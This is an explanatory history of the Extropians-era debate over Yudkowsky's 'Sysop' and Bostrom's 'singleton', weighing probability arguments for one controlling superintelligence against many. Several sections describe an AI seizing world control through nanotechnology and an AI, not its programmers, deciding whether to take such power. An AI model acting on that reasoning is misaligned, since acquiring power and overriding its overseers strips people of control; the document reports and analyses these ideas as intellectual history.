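# One Controlling Superintelligence or Many: The Sysop Proposal and the Case Against It

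## What the dispute is about and where it began

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list argued over who, if anyone, would govern a civilisation of minds far more intelligent than any human. Some expected a single agency to end up controlling everything within reach, and a few of them looked forward to it. Others thought this was dangerous, unlikely, or both.

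Two terms from the argument have lasted, "Sysop" and "singleton." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young theorist of artificial intelligence, used "Sysop," slang for a system operator, to name a benevolent superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all matter in human space and block coercion there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the more general term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The Sysop would be one of many kinds of singleton, some of which need no machine.

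### The Extropians list

The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine started in 1988 by Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy, and they printed fifty copies of the first issue. A few years later they founded the Extropy Institute to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the mailing list to 1991. At first only paying members could join. Nobody archived the early years, a loss that Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

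The group was never large. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members of the Institute and another 500 people who followed the list. The Institute's office was a room in More's apartment, but McClellan wrote that the real meeting place was online. Its members still wrote a great deal. One of several folders in the list's archive, *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages.

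Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, recalls some of the thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s: the economist Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden), Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko. Bostrom concedes that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print. He took part himself, so he is hardly a neutral witness. Still, several ideas that academic books later covered at length were first discussed, in rough form, in those postings.

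Most Extropians, by Goertzel's account, were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", meaning order that arises from many agents adjusting to one another without central direction. He later replaced it with "open society", which excludes central command because it stifles exploration and dissent. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) wrote that Extropians "seek neither to rule nor to be ruled." He argued that no body of experts can understand an economy made up of people like themselves, so many experiments running side by side will do better than one plan.

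This audience was especially unlikely to welcome a universal operating system. The dispute had begun by March 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, debated with another member whether a selfish person should try to transfer his own mind to a computer or help to design a "Sysop Mind". A year later, in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) explained why the idea made him nervous.

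### Minds beyond the human

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Members of the list had several reasons, whose origins Bostrom traces in his history, to expect one in the coming decades. The central argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. If people built a machine that surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual task, it could design a better machine than people could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

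There were other reasons to think the explosion was near. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, suggested that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Yudkowsky had in mind a method he called "seed AI", in which programmers would write a moderately intelligent program that could modify its own code, and let it make itself smarter.

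Uploading offered a route to machine intelligence for those who doubted that people would ever work out how to program a mind. It would involve scanning a particular brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, then running the network on a powerful computer. A good enough copy would have the memory and personality of the original, and it could run on faster hardware as soon as someone built it.

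Not everybody on the list accepted the conclusion. In 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the matter by organising a debate about Vinge's "singularity", his word for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and anyone could join the discussion on the list for two weeks that September.

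Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence, a transition called the takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days or months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. The speed affects who ends up in charge. A project with a month's head start may finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival begins, but if the takeoff lasts twenty years, the rival has time to copy, hire, spy, buy and legislate.

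The early arguments also rely on molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described machines called assemblers that would build almost any object by placing its molecules one by one. Bostrom writes that such machines could be used to turn sand into supercomputers, settle space cheaply or quickly stock a vast arsenal. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological assemblers are impossible. In 2005 Bostrom thought that no published technical critique had found a serious flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he admitted that little of the billions then going into "nanotechnology" had much to do with Drexler's vision.

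Some of the old messages are baffling without this background. A superintelligence without assemblers has to order parts, pay people and wait for factories, while one with assemblers can turn a design into an object almost at once. When people on the list wrote that the first superintelligence would simply take over, they were often assuming that it would use assemblers to carry out its plans in the physical world.

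### The singleton

Before the term caught on, people tended to picture one enormous mind. Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, thought that the first superintelligence would probably be a partnership between one person and a computer, which would rapidly enlarge its computer half. He saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. Asked whether he meant a single entity with a single ego, he said yes, but added that this was only one of many possibilities. The initiator might be a laboratory team or even a mailing list, the change might be slow, and there might be more than one entity afterwards.

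In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) could not make sense of this idea. He asked how such a large being would cope with complexity if it had no separate parts, and how it could have parts without any of them replicating or varying. He suspected that the word "singular" was the key to their whole disagreement.

Bostrom's concept gets round the puzzle because it concerns power and leaves the number of minds open. A singleton, wrote Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, is a power that faces no external competition, so that only physics and its own standards constrain it. His fuller statement came seven years later. There, Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gives the agency two powers:

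- It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether the threat comes from inside or outside.
- It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, taxation and the allocation of territory included.

"Highest level" is relative to what lies within reach, so two singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space were close enough to affect it.

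Bostrom deliberately gives varied examples of a singleton. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or an uploaded human who had become superintelligent and conquered the world. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. The machine might be nearly invisible to the people living under it, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving them alone.

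Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton is a moral code with nobody in charge, which tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. As more people adopt the code, life gets worse for those who haven't. If followers can monitor one another and punish cheats, then past some point even people who aren't convinced by the code do better by joining, and it spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards goals. He also counts a future in which all advanced cultures independently arrive at the same fundamental values. In that case, the "agency" consists of the shared values and everyone who holds them.

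Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. A world federation formed by treaty in a thousand years would confirm it, but the Sysop scenario requires one machine to take charge. Evidence for the broader claim is therefore weak evidence for the narrower one, and participants in the debate did not always keep the two separate.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several agencies hold power at the highest level and none can overrule the rest. Today's world of sovereign states is multipolar, though whether it will stay that way is part of the dispute. Whether an outcome is multipolar also doesn't depend on the number of minds, since a million superintelligences under one enforceable law form a singleton, while two that can each block the other do not.

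### Control and uniformity

Central control and uniformity can each exist without the other. Many people who hear "one controlling system" nonetheless imagine a world where everyone is alike. Fiction encourages this association. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, for example, a handful of world controllers rule a conditioned, conformist population.

A singleton can have control without imposing uniformity. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which has a monopoly on certain decisions although its people agree about very little. In his 1998 message on zone barriers, he wrote that a singleton could even maintain a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside its borders if it chose. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) added that the concept doesn't imply unity of mind or any particular goal. The goal might be to let humans and their successors live as they please without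 coercion.

Peter McCluskey, another member, replied that "noncoercive world government" would be the right name for such a thing, and that the phrase sounded odd for good reason. Bostrom (1998), in a second message in the same thread, answered with an example in which everyone is an upload. The singleton could arrange the computers so that no upload can physically harm another or steal its property, and no group can forcibly stop others from forming their own community. Within those limits the uploads could do as they like, so there could be as many ways of life as uploads under a single controller.

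Hanson had modelled a race to colonise space in which uniformity arises although no authority regulates the colonists. He told the list that he needed to assume only that some of our descendants want to expand and that they vary somewhat in how they go about it. Colonists who spend everything on speed reach new territory before those who stop to enjoy what they have, so selection fills the frontier with the fastest colonists. The colonies there would come to resemble one another closely.

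Bostrom counts convergence on shared values as a singleton, but he says the colonists' sameness does not make them one, because their race is wasteful for everyone and a singleton would have stopped it. Convergence produces a singleton only when it removes rivalry, so that agents with similar values can act together. Two colonists who each want their own descendants to fill the galaxy have the same goal in one sense, but they are still mortal rivals, and the outcome stays multipolar.

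### Forecast and verdict

The other confusion is between predicting a singleton and recommending one, since a person can do either without the other. Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis is more likely true than not. He also says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he gives separate reasons for wanting a good one, mainly that it could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot.

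Yudkowsky made a similar point in December 2001, when people treated the Sysop as a political programme. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, he called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". It would be up to the first benevolent superintelligence to determine whether anything like a Sysop was needed.

Yudkowsky merged the two questions more than others did because he had argued in 1998 that if some course of action is objectively moral, we can rely on superintelligent beings to be bound by the same reasoning. If that is right, predicting what they will do comes close to judging what ought to happen. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," a remark Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a message that December. Bostrom noted that some very intelligent humans are wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence at which wickedness becomes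 impossible. Anyone who shares his doubt has to ask separately what superintelligent beings will do and what ought to happen.

Whether people think a singleton would be good affects whether one will form, at least for as long as human choices count. Bostrom observes that support for creating a singleton may grow if people come to believe that only a singleton can avert some catastrophe, and that their resistance may keep it from forming if they judge the risks too high.

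The dispute produced three positions. Supporters of a single system argue that a benevolent one would be the best available arrangement, because only an agency that can overrule everyone could stop some dangers. Opponents argue that nobody should hold such power and that several independent centres are safer, freer or more inventive. A third view is that the choice matters less than either side supposes, because diversity and random exploration would persist no matter what was in control.

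The dispute is partly about values, and much of the rest is about three questions of fact. Can any one project gain a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to stop all others from catching up? If several superintelligences existed, would they stay separate? What would have to be true about physics and minds for one system to take over everywhere?

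## The proposal for a benevolent Sysop

Yudkowsky defended the Sysop idea on the list for more than a year before giving his fullest description of it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Most of the work's nearly three hundred pages concern how to build a Friendly AI, his term for one that helps people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He describes the Sysop in about five pages, in a section headed as an interlude.

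### From Transition Guide to Sysop

The scenario starts with a Transition Guide, his name for a Friendly AI so far beyond human intelligence that it could affect the world in ways no group of people could. The Guide comes before any Sysop and may never build one. It first has to decide whether to acquire great power at all.

Yudkowsky had little doubt that an AI could become powerful enough to act as Sysop. He argued that an AI that worked out how proteins fold could order custom DNA and custom protein from two commercial laboratories, and would have nanotechnology once they filled the orders. This now looks too quick, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most known proteins by the early 2020s and no molecular assemblers have followed. But his argument didn't depend much on this example, because he thought superhuman intelligence would bring enormous power with or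 without special machinery.

He thought the Guide should move as fast as possible to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get. People fear power, he wrote, because they live among humans, who have an innate tendency to abuse it. He attributed that tendency to evolution and saw no reason to expect it in other kinds of minds. He added that his conclusion depended strictly on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power.

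If the takeoff is hard and the Guide decides in favour of a Sysop, he expected roughly this:

1. The Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop, or enlarges itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with tiny machines, of whatever kind turns out to be the limit of technology.
4. Everyone alive gets a choice. They can become uploads and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, there being about six billion people at the time, or they can stay on Earth, perhaps just to think it over.

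The share is generous, at about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms per person, a third of the mass of the largest asteroid, although nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium from the Sun. As a rule of thumb, he thought it seemed fair to let those who stayed on Earth keep the planet if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. The Earth is about one part in 333,000 of that mass, so some 18,000 people would be enough.

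Uploads pose a problem that Drexler had noticed in *Engines of Creation*, because they can copy themselves as fast as any other software. If the Sysop redivided everything whenever a new person appeared, copying could leave all of humanity poor within seconds. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the matter once and tracking ownership afterwards. Anyone creating a new citizen would have to give them at least one "Minimum Living Space". He suggested that this might be enough computing power to run at full speed and keep forming new memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. Someone whose share held a thousand of these minimums could make at most 999 copies. The copies would all live at the minimum, but a childless neighbour would keep a full share.

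The Sysop might be entirely invisible to somebody who hated the appearance of interference. He could do what he liked with any matter he owned, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error, as a computer user does when a program tries something forbidden. Yudkowsky was embarrassed by this picture and said that it sounded like a child's fantasy. He offered it only to show that unlimited power doesn't have to mean meddling.

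### The aggressor in the deck

The case for having a Sysop begins with Yudkowsky's criticism of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most of humanity consists of uploads who live in "polises", communities of trillions of minds that run on hardware a few metres across. The polises are independent and at peace. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why everyone has become peaceful, when one aggressor is enough to start a war.

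He also couldn't see how such a world would come about. He imagined every seed AI founding its own polis as it passed the human level, so that people could choose whichever definition of Friendliness they preferred. In his example, fifteen of these AIs arrive in a row. Twelve are good, two are evil but keep to themselves, and the fifteenth is an evil aggressor that consumes everyone in the Solar System who isn't already behind the defences of an existing superintelligence. He wrote that such an aggressor would eventually appear, just as you will turn up the ace of spades if you flip through a deck of cards for long enough.

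Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning about weapons in September 1999. He argued that if the "good guys" decline to conquer the world each time someone invents a powerful new weapon, a bad guy will eventually conquer it first. He wanted Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, to take over the world as soon as it had working nanotechnology. Another member answered that such "control freaks" scared him more than anything else about the future. The Sysop proposal would give control to a superintelligence designed for that role instead of a company.

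The comparison with cards assumes too much, because a deck always contains an ace of spades, while nobody knows whether future AIs are certain to include an aggressor. Suppose instead that each new superintelligence has the same chance *p* of being an aggressor, whatever came before it. The chance that none of the first *n* is an aggressor is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance drops below a half at the sixty-ninth system, and is about 37% after a hundred and under 1% after five hundred.

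Everything here depends on the risk staying where it is. If each new system is safer than the last, the chance of never meeting an aggressor can stay above zero however many systems arrive. The test is whether all the separate risks, added together without end, come to a finite total. Three patterns that all start at 1% give very different futures:

| Risk from each new system | No aggressor in the first 100 | In the first million | Ever |
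|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the system's place in the sequence | 95% | 87% | 0% |
| Half the risk of the system before | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The phrase "sooner or later" can be misleading. In the middle pattern, an aggressor is certain to appear eventually, but the chance that one has appeared doesn't exceed 50% until there have been about 10³⁰ systems.

The risk might fall because later builders could copy designs that had already proved safe, and existing superintelligences could inspect a new one before anybody switched it on. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a group of superintelligences able to vet every newcomer and stop the bad ones is already close to being a singleton. But that reply concedes that a group of minds, rather than one operating system, could stop aggressors. The argument shows a need for something that stops them, but leaves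 open what it is.

The sequence might also be short. If seven systems claim all the matter in the Solar System, nobody can start an eighth, and each has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, there is a 93% chance that none of them is.

The formula also treats every draw as independent. When another member, den Otter, suggested building several Sysops so that one could back up another, Yudkowsky replied that several individuals with the same architecture would be asking for trouble. He was right about backups, since every copy would share any hidden flaw in the design. But for the same reason, a hundred copies of one design are hardly more likely to include an aggressor than a single copy is. The risk is greatest when many projects build very different minds.

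A Sysop would also face a repeated risk of failure. As it rewrote itself and spread to other stars, every century would bring some chance of a fault or of value drift, an unintended change in its aims. With a 1% chance of failure per century, it would have a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. To have the same chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to hold the risk down to one in ten million per century. Supporters can answer that the risk would fall quickly because a superintelligence would keep getting better at checking itself. That may be true, but people who prefer many systems can say much the same about the risk from newcomers, and in 2001 nobody had evidence of how fast either risk would fall.

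### The sealed community

The deck argument is weaker if defence is easier than attack, because established communities can then hold off an aggressor. Present technology favours attack, as no shield will withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky admitted that either attack or defence could have the advantage at the limit of possible technology, but he thought that perfect defences would create a worse problem.

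He used the term "hell polis" for a polis with unbreakable walls, inside which a ruling class creates trillions of conscious beings in order to torture them. Everyone outside may know about it and be horrified, but no one can get through the walls to stop it.

A Sysop would prevent it by being in place before the walls went up. People could still live in many separate communities, each with its own virtual operating system, or "Sysop skin", running on top of the real one. If somebody wrote a virtual system that allowed them to create and abuse another conscious being, the underlying system would intervene. The Sysop would also keep a presence on Earth, in case someone there used a home computer to create an AI that could be tormented.

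To stop someone from making minds suffer on a home computer, the Sysop would have to know what every program does well enough to tell a suffering mind from a spreadsheet or a novel. It would have to examine everyone's computer, including those of decent people it might never interrupt. It would also have to arrive everywhere first, because a hell polis that finished its defenses a week earlier would be out of reach for good. Anyone persuaded by the argument therefore has a reason to hurry.

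The Sysop itself could also go wrong in this way, and all of human space would then be the hell polis. Suppose there are a thousand polises of equal size, each with a 1% chance of becoming a hell. On average ten of them will, and at least one almost certainly will. If a single Sysop ruled the same population and also had a 1% chance of going wrong, there would be a 99% chance that nobody is tortured and a 1% chance that everybody is.

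The expected number of victims is the same in both cases. Someone who cannot accept even one hell polis will prefer the Sysop, while someone who most fears a universal hell will prefer the thousand polises. To make a case that doesn't depend on temperament, a supporter has to show that a Sysop is less likely to go bad than an average polis. Yudkowsky tried to do this in much of the rest of *Creating Friendly AI*, which attempts to design a mind whose goals would stay good as it grew. In his version of the *Diaspora* world, by contrast, the founders all pick their own definitions of Friendliness, and some pick terribly. The sealed community is therefore a strong reason to want a working Sysop, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

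### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

Yudkowsky addressed that question in March 2000, when he was arguing with people who would rather become superintelligent themselves than trust a machine. One of them, who signed as sayke, hoped to escape to Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky replied that even the Andromeda galaxy wouldn't be far enough, and that the only defence against a malevolent "Power", a common term for a superintelligence on the list, was to be a Power yourself.

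But suppose a thousand people all want to be Powers. He thought it was probably physically impossible for them to rise at the same pace, so they would have to fight, and each would have a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, but that is still three hundred times better.

The 0.1% figure is one divided by a thousand, which assumes that the rivals are evenly matched and that exactly one survives. Let *c* be the chance that they settle into a peace in which all of them live. Each rival's chance of survival is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/1000, which exceeds 30% when *c* is above about 30%. So the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely the rivals are to coexist, and the number of rivals hardly affects it.

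Twelve days later, Den Otter objected that 0.1% was only the worst case, which he called the "highlander" scenario after the film in which there can be only one. He thought the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand and that its members could make a deal. He argued that if the threat of mutual destruction had kept the peace among irrational humans, it should certainly work for highly rational Powers.

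Yudkowsky conceded more than his first message suggested he would. He accepted that a stable peace among Powers was physically possible and put its chance at 20–40%. The midpoint of that range is 30%, the same chance he had given the Sysop.

His main objection was that the rivals would never get that far, because they would have to go from basement laboratories to full superintelligence without anyone pulling ahead or gaining the ability to strike first at any point. He thought upgrading was a runaway process, so the first person able to rewrite his own source code would leave the rest behind and write a Sysop at once, for fear that somebody else would do it first. He also expected nanotechnology to be useful for war well before anyone could use it to enhance a brain. And he doubted that an upgraded person would still be the same person, which matters if the aim is to survive.

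This is a better argument than the one about a thousand fighters, but it doesn't support a gap of three hundred to one unless the rivals' chance of arriving together is tiny. By then both men were using 10–70% as a reasonable range for the Sysop's chance of success. If rivals who arrive together have a 30% chance of a stable peace, they do better than a Sysop with a 10% chance whenever their chance of arriving together is above one in three. They do worse than a Sysop with a 70% chance even if they are certain to arrive together. Yudkowsky's range for the uploaders ran from 0.1% down to a ten-millionth of one per cent, so he was treating a joint arrival as practically impossible. He supported that claim about the speed of takeoff with engineering intuition.

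A smaller group changes the result even without peace. If three evenly matched rivals fight to the death, each has a 33% chance of winning, slightly better than 30%. Yudkowsky answered that a small group was less likely to obtain the nanotechnology it would need. This is plausible, but it is a different objection from the first.

He didn't explain how he arrived at the 30% either. If it is roughly right, it supports his case, though he didn't spell this out. When each attempt to build a trustworthy superintelligence has a 30% chance of success, two independent attempts both succeed 9% of the time, and three all succeed less than 3% of the time. If a single failure is fatal to everyone, it is much better to try only once. But a 70% chance of failure is also a reason not to try yet. He set that option aside because he expected dangerous nanotechnology to arrive whatever he did.

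The two men's disagreement over the numbers reflected a deeper one about control. Den Otter said he would rather fight a thousand peers than one vastly superior Power, because a person who is losing to equals can still outwit them or make deals. Yudkowsky thought this was an instinct that people present as prudence. He argued that control is worth having only if it improves your chance of survival, and that anyone who has to fight has already lost. He urged den Otter to think of the Sysop as an operating system, but den Otter replied that he knew from using Windows 95 that an operating system could be an enemy.

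### Leaving the decision to the AI

Yudkowsky regarded a Sysop as only a means, so he left the decision about whether there should be one to the AI acting as Transition Guide, rather than to its programmers. Whether a Sysop is desirable depends on what would happen with and without one, and the Transition Guide could judge that far better. If somebody showed that the deck of cards and the hell polis were not real problems, or that a Sysop wouldn't solve them, he would no longer have a reason to expect one.

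Yudkowsky even listed claims that would lead a Friendly AI to set up many independent civilisations if they were true:

- No single mind is trustworthy enough to rule alone.
- A civilisation that depends on one system could lose everything at once.
- Imposing one basic moral rule on everybody is wrong, even if the rule is this one.
- People who hate Sysops would suffer more frustration under one than the victims of hell polises would suffer without one.

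He described all of these as factual statements. The second more or less is one, but the third is a moral claim, and it is hard to see what observation could settle it. The fourth requires someone to decide how much frustration is as bad as torture. A superintelligence might reason about such things better than people do, but it would start from whatever its programmers had taught it about right and wrong, so they would have more influence over the choice than his account suggests.

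By December 2001 Yudkowsky was writing in capital letters that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He said it was one possible outcome, given certain assumptions. He was answering Robert Bradbury, who had described a future in which people could evolve only as far as their "overlords" were willing to allow. Yudkowsky complained that this assumed the Sysop would sometimes refuse. He said people kept picturing a tribal chief who hands out favours, however much he explained. He wrote "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked" and told readers to leave the Singularity "blank".

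Six minutes later he sent the list a defence of it. Another member, the novelist Damien Broderick, had asked him to forward a message from SL4, a second mailing list where people discussed the Singularity. Yudkowsky argued in the message that the motives of a superintelligence could be as solid and impartial as physical law. He reasoned that if such a mind has no interest in your sex life, your privacy is as safe as if the mind were outside the Solar System. He explained that the scenario was meant to show that the danger of war between superintelligent beings had at least one comprehensible solution.

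So Yudkowsky stopped using the scenario to explain his views, but he didn't withdraw either of the arguments behind it. His diagnosis may well be right about critics who dread a meddling chief, since they could be projecting human habits onto a machine. It doesn't apply to Den Otter, who worried that the programmers would make a mistake. Yudkowsky had agreed that the odds of failure might be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

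### Relatives of the Sysop

Extropians had discussed automatic government years earlier under the name "nanarchy". Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N* credits the term to Mark S. Miller and defines it as law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without human control. The magazine *Extropy* carried a forum on nanarchy in its twelfth issue. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the contributors as Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and Dinkelacker.

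*Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* dates the forum to 1994 and describes it as part of Hanson's email debate with Drexler and others. Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Drexler feared, and he was afraid of trying to solve politics with "nano-robots to rule us all". If the technology comes gradually, ordinary institutions have time to adapt, and there is less reason to hand everything to robots that nobody can overrule.

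More edited the magazine that published the discussion, but none of the articles listed under his name has a title that suggests he proposed this idea or anything similar. "Order Without Orderers" and "Deep Anarchy", published under his earlier name, Max T. O'Connor, suggest the opposite. So does his principle of spontaneous order, which IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand.

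In Gordon Worley's "Unix Scenario", the Sysop is not conscious. It has complete control over reality, as the "root" account does over a Unix computer, but it enforces its rules automatically, like the laws of physics. Yudkowsky thought this was psychologically better than his own version, because people don't mistake a law of nature for a chief. He also thought it was less plausible, but didn't explain why.

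One likely reason is that coercion is hard to recognise. A laser aimed at your house may be a weapon, or it may be measuring the roof at your request. To tell the difference, the system has to understand consent, and a process that understands consent starts to resemble a mind. When sayke asked for a "very dumb sysop" that would only manage uploads, Yudkowsky replied that it was probably not technologically possible.

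In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) saw two strong options for the future. "AI Big Brother", much less liberal than the Sysop, would be a dictator with stability as a main goal. It would keep the peace, make people prosperous and stop humans from ever creating dangerously advanced technology. "AI Buddha" would be free to improve itself without limit, guided by a principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice.

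Big Brother and AI Buddha both differ from the Sysop. Big Brother would freeze technology, while the Sysop would let people become anything they liked so long as they didn't coerce anyone. AI Buddha would protect the individual less than its name suggests, because it has to balance choice with happiness and growth. When two beings want incompatible things, it sides with whichever choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. Goertzel still tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but he wanted a great deal of research on more primitive AIs before anyone decided.

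In 2012 he returned to something closer to Big Brother. His "AI Nanny" would be only mildly more intelligent than humans, with worldwide powers of surveillance. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including superintelligence, until people better understood how to proceed. One version was temporary and would eventually hand power to a more intelligent successor. A temporary ruler has to stay reliable for decades or centuries, while the Sysop has to do so for as long as there are people to protect, so the Nanny has far fewer chances to fail. But unlike the Sysop, it has to be willing to give up its power on schedule.

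By 2004, Yudkowsky had changed what he wanted the first superintelligence to aim at. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", he proposed that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and it would become a Sysop only if people would want one on reflection. This fits his earlier insistence that programmers shouldn't decide. But the machine would still need enough power to carry out the result and to stop anyone from interfering first.

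A few months earlier, Goertzel had raised a difficulty with an AI that would adopt the values people endorse after careful thought, and it applies here as well. He noted that the outcome might depend on how everyone's wishes were combined, and that people might agree on something false. Most would want to keep belief in God, for example, which he regarded as a mistake with bad effects. One could ask what wiser humans would want, but deciding what counts as wiser requires a moral standard from somewhere else.

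### Building no superintelligence at all

Yudkowsky now opposes building superintelligence. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend, and they expect one built with anything like present methods to kill everybody, whoever builds it and however good their intentions.

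Yudkowsky still expects a superintelligence to overpower everyone else, and he still thinks one bad one is enough to cause disaster. But he now thinks it is far less likely to be benevolent. In 2000 he thought a 30% chance was worth taking because every alternative looked worse, and *Creating Friendly AI* put a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment in its list of policies. He now wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty, monitor the world's advanced computer chips, and shut down any project that breaks the agreement.

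## The case that only a singleton can solve some problems

Yudkowsky's two main arguments for a Sysop each depended on a villain, an aggressor in one and a torturer behind unbreakable walls in the other. Bostrom thought that even if many independent agents all behaved sensibly and wished nobody harm, they could compete away everything that people value, and that in some circumstances only a singleton could stop them.

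Bostrom set this out in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which begins by questioning the comforting belief that evolution tends to improve things. He thought the record of life on Earth, from bacteria to creatures with music and friendship, was weak evidence for that belief. Creatures who can wonder about evolution exist only where it happened to produce them, so they will always find apparent progress in their past, however rare such histories are. The traits evolution selects for may also change once minds are software.

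### Two futures nobody chose

In Bostrom's first dystopia, uploads can buy any mental skill they lack. An upload that is bad at arithmetic buys a module to do it, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Each module does its job better than the upload's own faculties. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on thinking for themselves to people who grow their own vegetables as a pleasant hobby. They earn less than their neighbours and gradually fall behind.

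The resulting economy might be cleverer and more productive than anything that exists today, but it would consist of modules trading with each other, and possibly none of them would be conscious. Conscious life could end this way without anyone deciding to end it, because each purchase that led to that outcome would have been reasonable.

In the second dystopia, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that people may sing, joke and dance partly because these things take a lot of time and energy, so doing them well shows a possible mate or ally how healthy and clever you are. A mind that can let a trusted examiner inspect its code doesn't need to show off this way. If the benefits of play no longer outweigh the resources it uses, the minds that multiply will be the ones that skip it.

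Bostrom returned to the question of whether the workers would mind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* He warns readers not to imagine how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families again, since the workers might be quite different. Employers would probably copy people who like working. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds the question of whether happiness helps anyone work harder, and mentions that it may often be convenient to copy a worker for one task and then switch the copy off. Even if the workers were happy, Bostrom's 2004 objection would still apply, because he thought a world without love, play or curiosity had lost most of what makes life good.

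Competition has this much force only when competitors have little to spare, and Bostrom expected copying to leave them with little. People in rich countries earn far more than they need to survive because output has grown faster than population. Uploads could copy themselves so quickly that their population would grow faster than output. Suppose an upload earns $10 an hour and its hardware costs $1 an hour to run. Making copies is very profitable, so uploads multiply and undercut one another until the wage is close to $1. An upload that spends a tenth of its time writing poetry can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads that own hardware, or anything else that copying cannot multiply, can still afford to write poetry.

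### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if their lives contain the things that make life worth living, and he distinguishes two ways they might be outcompeted. They might lose what they own and die out, or they might keep it all, and even grow richer, while their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

A group can grow much richer while its share of total wealth shrinks to almost nothing. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, but one grows at 2% a year because it takes holidays and the other at 3% because it doesn't. After five hundred years, the first group is about 20,000 times as rich as when it began, but it owns less than 1% of the total. If property rights hold, its members may be content. This outcome can be acceptable to someone who wants good lives to exist, but it is a nearly total loss for anyone who wants most of the universe's resources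 to go towards such lives. With so small a share, the group may also be unable to stop the others from changing the law.

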